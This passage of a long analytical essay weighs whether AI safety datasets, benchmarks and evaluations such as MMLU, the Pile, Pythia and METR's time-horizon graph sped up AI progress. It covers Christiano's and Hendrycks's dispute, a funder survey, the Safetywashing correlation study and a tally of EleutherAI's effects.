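On Christiano's values, speeding up AI is clearly good if 0.9 of a day comes back later, but if nothing comes back, the whole day is lost however valuable later days are. His range includes both cases, and he called the sign of the effect ambiguous. He leaned towards thinking the trade was good because a later day might be worth much more than two earlier ones. For policy, he thought one extra day in 2023 was already far better than two a few years earlier, and he expected several more doublings.

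People who accept the toy model of serial time have a reason to use the column where all days are worth the same, because a later day is no more useful than an early one for research that must be done in sequence. The trade then loses time unless a lost day is regained in full.

Christiano's estimate that the benefits are 5 to 10 times the harm already assumes that some of the time lost to acceleration is regained later, so a critic who rejects that assumption should use a lower ratio. If the regained time cancels half the original harm, leaving it out doubles the harm and lowers the ratio to between 2.5 and 5. If it cancels 80%, the ratio falls to between 1 and 2. Publishing would still do more good than harm in both cases, but the margin in the second is thin given that the estimate is a wild guess.

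The benefit side is even less certain. Christiano did not calculate it, and it depends on people acting on what they learn.

### Which points concern agents only

Several of Christiano's arguments apply only to language-model agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps. He thought agents were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI, because people can read the steps and a good agent can reach a given level of ability with a weaker model. The guess of half a day was also about agents. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models, and he worried that they might be spending only millions on agents, leaving many easy improvements for later.

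He applied the same reasoning to AI investment in general, but more cautiously. He pointed out that the time given back must average zero across all kinds of progress, because speeding up everything by one day brings powerful AI exactly one day closer. Neglected areas give back more than average and heavily funded ones less. He put software above zero and computer chips well below it.

Christiano's arguments about agents look weaker in 2026. Companies now invest heavily in agents, so by his reasoning, slower progress later would offset less of any further speed-up. His safety argument also assumed that people would build agents from readable parts, and he expected it to matter less for systems that developers optimise as a whole. Developers have since made much of their progress in coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning. His general case for informing people does not depend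 on these arguments.

### The funder's survey

In 2023 Open Philanthropy was planning to fund benchmarks, similar to ARC Evals' work, of what AI agents can do in the real world. Cotra, who was leading the project, expected it to bring superhuman AI sooner but thought the benefits would outweigh this. She worried about the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when many people could each take a risky step alone. The most optimistic person tends to go ahead, even if most of the others think the step harmful.

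In *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*, Ajeya Cotra (2023) describes asking 47 fairly senior people whether the plan would be good or bad on the whole. (An RFP, or request for proposals, is a funder's invitation to apply for grants.) All 47 had worked full-time for years on reducing extreme risks from AI, and 30 of them replied.

| Overall view | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
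| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Many respondents were less comfortable than the table suggests. When Cotra asked for their first instinct, only 16 were favourable and 11 felt torn. Oliver Habryka leaned positive but said his view depended on how much frontier research on agents the grants would pay for. He thought training runs costing less than $1 million were probably fine, but one costing $5 million seemed bad. Nate Soares had no idea what to think. He feared that evaluations would give people a false sense of security, and he saw no workable plan for what to do once an evaluation revealed a dangerous ability.

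The survey is good evidence that Open Philanthropy was not acting against the view of most experts in its own circle. Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 would still have been in favour. But Cotra chose whom to ask and gave her own view in the email. The respondents included Christiano and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. She also asked people to ignore what else Open Philanthropy could do with its time and money, which is the main concern of some critics. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the most favourable respondents, thought there was about a 50% chance that Cotra had something better to do.

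Open Philanthropy went ahead with the plan, which Cotra (2023) announced in *Two New Requests for Proposals* on 10 November, four days before she published the survey. Open Philanthropy expected to give $0.3 million to $3 million per benchmark over six months to two years. ARC Evals could not apply because Cotra was married to Christiano.

The funder excluded projects to build more capable agents and suggested that grantees could reduce some risks by keeping their benchmarks private. Its staff acknowledged that a team measuring agents has to put some work into making a capable one, but they wanted most of the effort to go into measurement. This roughly addressed Habryka's concern, though there is no clear distinction between testing an agent properly and improving it.

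### Who used the graph

By 2025 METR's graph was reaching far more people than a typical benchmark does. A Google DeepMind engineer quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* described the benchmark as many people's introduction to the case that AI will be important. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that the whole tech world could seem to be waiting for the next update.

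In 2026 a person who had written one of METR's tasks, and was now less proud of that work, argued that METR's time horizon graph had helped investors and AI companies more than the public. The critic looked at the most influential articles that cited the graph. A New York Times article described techno-optimists and people worried about safety both using it for their own ends. An Atlantic article used it as evidence that AI was not a financial bubble. In January 2026 Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of Sequoia, a leading venture capital firm, cited METR when they wrote that if there was "one exponential curve to bet on", it was the performance of agents on long tasks. Venture capitalists tend to copy one another, so the critic thought the graph had probably increased funding for AI.

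That is plausible, but three articles are weak evidence, and the critic admitted that the review was neither unbiased nor comprehensive. Nobody seems to have traced a particular investment to the graph. Sequoia could also judge AI companies by their products and sales, and may have cited METR to explain investments it would have made anyway.

The critic also argued that the graph taught ordinary people little, because they could already see what AI can do by using it. But investors can use AI too, and they have better access to the companies, so by the same reasoning the graph should have taught them no more than it taught the public.

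The earlier guess was that the investment ChatGPT attracted might bring AGI one to two weeks closer. If METR's graph had a tenth of that effect, it would bring AGI roughly a day closer. The tenth is only an assumption and may be too high. Even one day would matter to people who value each day before AGI, and they would want to know what the public gained from the graph.

This downside would be hard to avoid without losing the benefit. Some defenders of benchmarks want to convince people in the tech industry and in government who think AI is a fad. Evidence good enough to persuade a sceptical legislator can also persuade a sceptical investor, who may act sooner.

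### The comparison with Moore's law

The same critic compared the graph with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular rate. Gordon Moore, the chip-company founder it is named after, said in 2000 that it had become "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy". Chip companies knew they would fall behind if they did not keep up with the curve, so they all invested enough to do so. The critic thinks METR's graph also partly causes the trend it describes. For this to happen, companies would only have to accept the line as the normal pace and plan to match it, even if they never trained on METR's tasks.

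METR published the graph on 19 March 2025, after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the graph cannot have created the trend that runs from GPT-2 to that model. It could still have helped to sustain or speed up the trend since then.

Much of the acceleration in time horizons began before anyone outside METR could have treated the graph as a target. Kwa and colleagues originally estimated a doubling time of 207 days, but they had already calculated 143 days from the models of 2024 alone. That second estimate rests on few models. The doubling time has since fallen to about 110 days, which is consistent with the critic's view but could have many causes, including new training methods and the use of AI in research.

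The same reply also likened AI progress to a law of physics, because a model's ability depends on its size, data and computing power. The comparison goes too far, because scaling laws may predict how much ability a given amount of computing power will produce, but people decide how much to buy. If the graph encourages them to spend more, it can affect progress without changing any scaling law.

A company would find it difficult to optimize a model directly for METR's time horizon, because METR keeps some tasks private, requires the companies that host open models to retain no data from those tasks, and takes at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model. But a company could write its own long software tasks and train on those. The critic believes that companies do try to raise their models' time horizons and that this has noticeably driven recent progress. Companies also have a commercial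 reason to want agents that can do longer tasks, so it is hard to say how much METR's measure adds.

### Do scores lead to political action?

Other critics worry less about speeding up AI and doubt that measurements do any good. One campaigner argued that no scientific result would replace advocacy, because most people know too little about AI to understand a score without explanation. A forum commenter complained that each new benchmark leads safety researchers to raise concerns, which the people with power ignore. On this view, only an obvious change in what AI can do, or a serious accident, would make governments act.

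Another campaigner went further and called evaluations harmful. Evaluators assume that somebody will stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, but the campaigner knew of no case where an outside evaluation had forced a company to block, delay or restrict one. The campaigner also thought companies should have to prove that their work was safe, whereas testing lets them continue until an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous. Evaluators may be reluctant to demand such proof because they depend on the companies for access to their models.

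A related worry is that honest results can reassure people too much. If an evaluator reports that a model cannot yet cause a catastrophe, a politician may turn to other problems and later regret it.

Defenders replied that laws do exist, citing the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and South Korea's framework act. One said that evaluators had often been instrumental in getting such laws passed and taken seriously. Defenders also argued that a government can regulate more easily once somebody has worked out how to test a model. A law that restricts AI above some level of danger needs a way to tell when a model has reached it.

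The argument about readiness is persuasive, but the claim about passing laws needs more evidence, because none of the defenders pointed to a vote or a clause that a particular measurement had changed. The clearest evidence of the METR graph's influence is in advice to governments. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls the graph a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts writes for policymakers, and the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, cited the graph when calling for stronger safeguards. Even the task-writer who criticized METR thought influence on governments was the best counter-argument, because governments' interests are probably closer to the public's than companies' are.

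### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Kwa and colleagues point out that many frontier developers have promised to use measures of particular abilities to decide what precautions their models need. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that a company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the cause is plausibly AI's own work, not just extra computing power.

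METR spent months investigating this inside Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises them. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's help with research probably explained most of the acceleration.

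Cotra, who had not worked on the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Earlier that week, Anthropic had said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

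The order of events suggests that METR's work may have pushed Anthropic to make the announcement, but does not prove it. Anthropic was already close to announcing, had its own data, and gave a different reason from METR's. The outside assessment did at least make it harder for the company to stay vague. Whether this reduces risk depends on what Anthropic now does differently.

The assessment changed some experts' minds. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, became much more inclined to think that AI will soon automate AI research, and moderately more inclined to expect an "intelligence explosion", in which progress keeps accelerating until AI far exceeds human ability. He and Mowshowitz already followed AI closely, so Christiano's claim that insiders have little to learn from published measurements is not always right.

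METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic also has a commercial interest in secrecy, so its stated reason doesn't prove that sharing the evidence would have helped competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing. An evaluator can therefore warn the public while giving competitors less help, but readers have to trust a judgement they can't fully check.

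## How researchers have tried to measure and total the spillover

In 2022 Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside proposed a strict rule in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of forum posts, that people doing large-scale safety research should be cautious and not make AI more capable "in the name of safety". They also proposed following the working habits of the machine-learning field and improving institutions and incentives as well as technology.

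Hendrycks and Woodside accepted that a larger gain in safety might one day justify an advance in capabilities, but thought researchers still had plenty of safety problems to study without advancing capabilities. Even work that only improves safety could bring dangerous AI closer, because companies are more likely to deploy systems that look safe. Hendrycks and Woodside considered this kind of spillover very small and disregarded it. They argued that anyone who worried about it would also have to stop warning people about AI, because warnings draw attention and investment too.

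Hendrycks and Woodside wanted researchers to measure spillover instead of trusting their intuition. Their example was anomaly detection, in which a model flags inputs unlike those it learned from. More accurate image models also tend to be better at this, so a researcher can raise the safety score by building a better image model. They wanted methods that improve detection by more than the model's accuracy would predict. They calculated that, on the existing trend, a model with perfect accuracy would reach only about 88% on the usual measure of detection, so better image models alone would not solve the problem.

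Researchers can run this kind of check on a training method by training one model with it and one without, but the check doesn't work for a benchmark or a public dataset. MMLU doesn't change a model by itself, and its effects depend on what thousands of people do after seeing the scores.

### A questionnaire for safety papers

Hendrycks and Mazeika put the rule into practice with a list of 15 questions for researchers to answer about their own papers, six of which concern spillover. Researchers must explain how their work improves safety more than general capabilities, and name one way it could speed up capabilities or bring extreme risks closer. They also tick a box for each of four warning signs.

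Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in the form for five papers on other subjects. The table gives rough answers on how the four warning signs apply to MMLU, the Pile and Pythia.

| Warning sign | MMLU | The Pile | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work advances tasks that capabilities researchers usually study | Yes, answering questions | Yes, predicting text | Slightly |
| It improves or facilitates research on general goals such as prediction, reasoning or efficiency | Yes, by measuring progress | Yes, as training data | Yes, through a faster way to train small models |
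| In people, general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts the skill | Yes | Doesn't fit a dataset | Doesn't fit a set of models |
| Safety improves along with, or because of, other capabilities or the study of AI | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the study of AI |

MMLU does worst on the form. It consists largely of exams written for students and professionals, so education predicts how well people do on it. Its makers can say that it measures abilities without raising them, but the form also has a question about whether the work *facilitates* research on general goals. MMLU came out two years before the form, but Humanity's Last Exam would get much the same answers, and it came from the center that Hendrycks directs more than two years after the form.

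The last warning sign fits the Pile because EleutherAI argued that people can solve alignment only by building systems and experimenting on them. Hendrycks and Mazeika reject this type of argument because they think safety researchers can let the rest of the field build more capable models and then study those. For EleutherAI, that would have meant waiting three to six months for Meta's open models.

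Pythia does best, as expected of models built for study, but still shows two clear warning signs. The last one, if read literally, would apply to nearly all research on how models work.

The completed examples are more lenient than the questions. One concerns Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games that test whether an AI agent behaves morally. To run their experiments faster, its developers modified a popular software library to make GPT-2 generate text more efficiently. The form includes an acknowledgment that this "contributes to general capabilities research", but the box about general goals is empty because other tools already gave similar speed-ups.

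By that standard, EleutherAI could leave the box empty for the Pile, at least with respect to labs that have their own data. The questionnaire therefore relies on the same counterfactual judgement as the other methods, and leaves it to the people with the most reason to be generous. It also has no scale, so a minor efficiency trick gets the same tick as a dataset that made up most of a frontier model's training mix. Hendrycks and Mazeika sensibly say that no single answer is decisive, but they give no way to combine the answers.

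### Christiano's objection

In a forum discussion soon after ChatGPT came out, Christiano argued that avoiding all safety work with spillover would be a bad strategy. His main examples were RLHF and robustness research, which aims to make AI reliable in unusual or hostile conditions. He thought safety researchers who gave these up would lose realistic ways of making AI safer and gain only small delays.

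Hendrycks replied that many safety topics have little or no general spillover, including anomaly detection, transparency, most work on resisting deliberate attacks, and the search for hidden behaviour planted in a model. He agreed that the underlying goal was a better ratio of safety to capabilities. But he didn't want researchers to choose projects by estimating that ratio, because they are uncertain, compete with one another, and have strong incentives to talk themselves into capabilities work. He thought a plain instruction to minimise spillover would lead to better decisions.

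Hendrycks also gave InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback to follow instructions, as an example of what could go wrong. OpenAI's alignment team had worked on it. He said this work made ChatGPT arrive far earlier than it otherwise would have, which made Google more competitive and drew billions of dollars into the race to build AGI.

Christiano did not accept the ratio even as a goal. He suggested judging a project roughly by

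value = S − X × T

Here S is the project's safety progress, T is how much it speeds up AI, and X is the amount of safety progress that one unit of speed-up cancels. He compared a project that yields one unit of safety and no speed-up with another that yields ten units of safety and one of speed-up. Their values are 1 and 10 − X, so the second is better whenever X is below 9. Someone who maximises the ratio of safety to speed-up would always choose the first, however small its benefit, because its ratio is infinite.

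Much of the disagreement depends on the size of X, which neither of them estimated. Christiano complained that he had not seen a reasonable rough calculation from the safety community to support so much concern about spillover. His own guess about T was that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about spillover, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He thought that even an extra 10% of researchers working directly on capabilities might add only about 3%, because each additional researcher contributes less as the field gets more crowded and because progress depends so much on computing power.

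If progress were 1% faster, the field would finish ten years' work about 36 days sooner. That speedup is the effect of a tenth of the whole field, so a single dataset or exam should account for a small part of it. Christiano called this a rough argument and said people should look at the facts of each case. Some artifacts may well be exceptions, since a benchmark that every lab uses can have far more influence than one researcher's work in an average year.

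Christiano and Hendrycks also meant different things by spillover. Christiano pointed out that companies hesitate to use AI that is unreliable or confidently says false things, so any robustness or honesty research that works in practice will make AI products more valuable. Hendrycks replied that he was counting only general capabilities, which researchers can measure, and not commercial value. By his definition, METR's time-horizon graph has almost no spillover, because it does not make any model more capable. But if the graph persuaded investors to spend more, it could have sped up AI more than any dataset EleutherAI released.

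Hendrycks added that he could not name a leading model that had become more accurate because of interpretability research. But another participant cited a new model design as a sign that such research could inspire better ones, and thought safety researchers had produced some of the most valuable ideas in AI. Christiano replied that their clever ideas had mostly been irrelevant to progress. He thought people worried about safety had sped up AI almost entirely by persuading the field to spend more on bigger models, above all when OpenAI trained GPT-3. Those people had intended to advance capabilities, so he did not count this as an accidental by-product of safety work.

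Christiano thought critics should object to how OpenAI released ChatGPT, because offering it free to the public generated the excitement. Anthropic had trained a very similar chatbot earlier and used it for research without publicity. A similar argument could defend MMLU, since Google and Meta chose to advertise their scores on it.

His position is less helpful to EleutherAI. He was more sympathetic to the view that safety researchers should not build bigger models sooner to study them, because they can do most of that research later, when such models exist anyway. He called the question complicated and his answer only a best guess. His argument does not fully apply to EleutherAI, whose models were well behind the frontier, but EleutherAI did justify GPT-J as a way to get early access to larger models.

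The low estimates for most artifacts, often a few days, fit Christiano's guess. But Hendrycks's warning about self-serving judgement applies to some of the evidence behind them. EleutherAI itself claimed that its effect was very small, and Hendrycks claimed that compute explains most progress on MMLU.

### What *Safetywashing* measured

Two years after the questionnaire, Hendrycks and colleagues at CAIS and several universities used statistics instead. Their paper *Safetywashing*, named after the practice of presenting capability gains as safety gains, tested whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything that a more capable model would not get right by default.

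The researchers began with a table of scores for 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including MMLU, MATH, HellaSwag and LAMBADA. They separately analyzed 27 base models, which have not yet been trained to act as chatbots. They rescaled each test's scores to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that tests with a wide spread of scores would not dominate the analysis.

They then reduced each row to a single number with principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of columns on which the models differ most. For model i, the capabilities score is

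Cᵢ = w₁bᵢ₁ + w₂bᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂bᵢ₁₂

where the b's are the model's rescaled scores and the w's are the weights. This one number captured 70.8% of all the variation among the chat models and 78.3% among the base models. Llama-3 70B got 4.58, the much smaller Llama-3 8B got 1.10, and a tiny Qwen model with half a billion parameters got −7.56. In the discussion under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post that summarises the study, one of the researchers said that a plain average would probably have led to very similar conclusions.

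The last step was to compare the ranking of models by capabilities with their ranking on each safety benchmark. The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation, which without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capabilities and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. ρ is 100% when the two rankings are identical and −100% when one is the reverse of the other.

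To decide what counts as a high correlation, the researchers noted that their capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. For comparison, the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. The researchers treated anything below 40% as low. The table shows some of their results for chat models, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

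| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists tricks to get harmful answers | −31.4% |
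| Sycophancy test | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | It lacks hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capabilities. One of them is ETHICS, an earlier test by Hendrycks and others that supplied MMLU's Moral Scenarios questions. A company can raise its ETHICS score just by training a bigger model. WMDP scores also depend heavily on capabilities, but more capable models look less safe on WMDP because they know more about weapons.

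The choice of formula can matter as much as the subject being measured. Calibration is a model's ability to judge how likely it is to be right. One common measure of it, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on MMLU, while another, the root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. Humanity's Last Exam uses the second kind of measure, so its calibration figure probably measures something about a model that its accuracy figure does not.

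These correlations help readers judge claims of progress. If a company reports a better score on QuALITY as a safety achievement, readers can reasonably suspect that its model has simply become better at reading. The results can also help funders find problems that more capable models will not solve on their own, which was the researchers' main goal.

These correlations can change as models change. The post says TruthfulQA seemed less correlated with capabilities among weaker models. One commenter pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and also to have had more safety training, so a correlation could arise without capability causing safety. If companies began to remove hazardous knowledge from their best models, WMDP's correlation with capabilities could turn positive. The researcher who replied agreed that the correlations are not causal and depend on which models and tests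 a study includes.

A low correlation does not make a benchmark good, either. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for known risks. They also warn that scores can be a poor guide to harm. For example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones, so it failed about twice as often on the hateful requests. Hateful requests were also more common in real conversations, so by their method the model would give about six times as many bad answers to hateful requests as to requests about self-harm. The same problem affects any attempt to weigh safety gains against spillover, because safety scores don't measure the amount of risk.

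*Safetywashing* cannot show that a benchmark sped up AI, because its method describes what a test measures in existing models, and spillover depends on what developers do with the test. Suppose somebody writes a hard science exam, tests 26 finished models on it and never tells anyone. Scores on the exam might have a 90% correlation with capabilities, but the exam could not have influenced any of those models. If the same person publishes the exam and every lab starts trying to raise its models' scores on it, the correlation might still be 90%.

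The method would also be circular for MMLU and MATH, since both helped to define the capabilities score. It could not detect a benefit that all developers shared. If MMLU had helped every company improve its models by the same amount, the models' ranking and every correlation would be unchanged. The same problem affects Hendrycks's defence that compute explains most progress. Among base models, the study found a correlation of 96.5% between training compute and the capabilities score. This is strong evidence that compute separates better models from worse ones at a given time, but weaker evidence about what improved every developer's models.

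The study supports the critics on one point, though it doesn't measure it. Its authors describe a benchmark as an implicit competition between developers and say that popular benchmarks affect where effort and money go. Their post separates tests that researchers try to optimise from "diagnostic" tests, which check whether a model has reached some threshold, and says the study covers only the first kind. METR would presumably call its time horizons diagnostic.

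However, developers may not use a test as its maker intended. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes a set of unambiguous questions that its makers meant only as a comparison. Scores on that set have a 76.8% correlation with capabilities, yet Google DeepMind reported them as a safety result. The researchers concluded that developers largely ignore such instructions. If so, telling developers not to train for a capability test doesn't help much.

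### An attempt to add up EleutherAI's effects

In the comments under his 2022 interview with Connor Leahy, Michaël Trazzi tried to quantify EleutherAI's influence. He set the harm done by OpenAI's publication of the GPT-3 paper at −1 and used that as his unit. For each effect, he gave a range that he thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value.

| Effect of EleutherAI | Low end | High end |
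|---|---|---|
| Publishing the Pile | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Making machine-learning researchers more interested in scaling | −0.1 | −0.025 |
| Harm from future models it might release | −1 | −0.1 |
| Publishing GPT-J | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Making machine-learning researchers more interested in alignment | 0.2 | 1 |
| Four of five core members moving into alignment work | 0.25 | 1 |
| Making alignment researchers more interested in work on existing kinds of AI | 0.1 | 0.5 |
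| Creating a place where both groups talk and alignment has prestige | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| Total | −1 | 3.275 |

Trazzi added up each column, though he knew this was not a proper way to combine probabilities, and concluded that EleutherAI's effect was "plausibly net good".

Adding the ends gives a correct 80% range only if all eight estimates are wrong in the same direction at the same time. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and they will partly cancel. Assume that each range is symmetrical and roughly bell-shaped, and let hᵢ be half its width. The half-width of the total is then

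H = √(h₁² + h₂² + … + h₈²) = √0.708 ≈ 0.84

The central estimate of the total is 1.14, with an 80% range of about 0.3 to 2.0. On these assumptions, EleutherAI's effect has about a 4% chance of being negative. If the errors are perfectly correlated, as the simple sum requires, the chance is about 25%.

The truth probably lies between these cases, because the estimates share some sources of error. If Trazzi overrated the value of getting people to work on alignment, for instance, all four positive items are too high. The items also overlap, since a place where researchers hear about alignment is valuable largely because some of them become interested and change jobs, and the list counts those results separately. If the positive items together deserve half the credit he gave them, the middle of the total falls to about 0.1, which is close to zero for estimates this uncertain.

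The two artifacts on the list, the Pile and GPT-J, score much worse than the total. Adding the endpoints of their ranges gives −0.8 to 0.1. If their errors are independent, the combined range is about −0.7 to 0, nearly all of it harmful. The positive total comes entirely from the community and from people's careers.

EleutherAI's defenders could answer that the community would not have existed without the models. People joined because they wanted to replicate GPT-3, and Leahy thought machine-learning researchers took the group seriously because it did real work in their field. That is a good reason to credit some of the benefits to building the models, but a weaker defence of publishing them, since the volunteers would have learned much the same from training a model that stayed private. However, some might not have volunteered for a secret project.

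Trazzi suggested a more human reason for the releases. Thousands of people had gathered on the server and some had worked for months on an open model, so he could hardly imagine the leaders telling them not to publish it. A commenter replied that this eloquently described a general way in which people create extreme risks.

Trazzi's numbers for the artifacts are hard to reconcile with other claims. EleutherAI said the GPT-3 paper had done more than 99% of the damage, which would leave about 0.01 units for everyone who copied the model. Trazzi gave the Pile alone 10 to 40 times that amount. His stated reason was that AI companies, including leading ones, trained on it, but their use of it doesn't establish its impact.

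His upper figure for the Pile looks too high if the GPT-3 paper did a great deal of harm. If the unit is treated as time, which is a simplification, and the paper brought powerful AI a year closer, then the Pile would have brought it between five weeks and five months closer. But a large company could probably have replaced the Pile in one to three months, so in this simple model the Pile could not have brought powerful AI more than three months closer, even if all frontier progress had depended on it.

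The largest possible harm on Trazzi's list was from models that EleutherAI might release later. In hindsight, that harm was probably near the mild end of his range, because those models turned out to be Pythia and other research models far from the frontier. But he left out the help EleutherAI gave CoreWeave, which later supplied computing power to frontier labs. He also made the list too early to include Pythia's benefits for interpretability research. Nobody seems to have published a similar tally for CAIS, Epoch or METR.

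### The artifacts compared

A total in a single unit hides the facts needed to check it, so the table below lists some of those facts for the main artifacts. It gives the main channel through which each could have sped up AI (input, target, investment or people) and its closest substitute. The frontier column shows how close each artifact's users or results came to the most capable models. The last column lists only documented safety uses.

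| Artifact | Main channel | Nearest substitute | Distance from the frontier | Documented safety use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Input | C4 and CC-100, already public; RedPajama, two years later | Most of MT-NLG's training mix, but OpenAI, DeepMind and Google had their own data | Studies of memorisation |
| GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B | Input and people | Meta's open models, three to six months later | Well behind; frontier labs had stronger models | Fact editing; Redwood Research's studies |
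| Pythia | Input | LLM360's Amber, a year later | Far behind | Sparse autoencoders; studies of how models learn |
| LM Evaluation Harness | Target | Companies' own testing software | Used mostly for open models | Checking that safeguards leave general abilities intact |
| YaRN | Input | Meta's simpler method, two months earlier | Used by DeepSeek and in OpenAI's open models | No well-known example |
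| Common Pile | Input | Common Corpus, already public | Its models were about two years behind | No well-known example |
| *Deep Ignorance* models | Hardly any | Anthropic's filtering study, same month | Weaker than other open models of their size | Tests of safeguards against misuse |
| MMLU | Target | Another broad exam, perhaps a year later | Frontier labs reported scores for about four years | Part of the capabilities score in *Safetywashing* |
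| MATH | Input and target | OpenAI's easier GSM8K; later, generated problems | OpenAI trained GPT-4 on some of it | Research on supervising a model's reasoning steps |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Target | A similar exam by Scale AI and another partner | Labs report scores for their best models | Measuring overconfidence |
| FrontierMath | Target | A test made by OpenAI itself, perhaps four months later | OpenAI could see most of the problems | Mainly public information about progress |
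| WMDP | Target, but for lower scores | Labs' private tests of hazardous knowledge | Developers gain nothing general by optimising for it | Removing hazardous knowledge and checking filters |
| METR's time horizons | Investment and target | Companies' own data on long tasks | Measures the frontier directly | Advice to governments |
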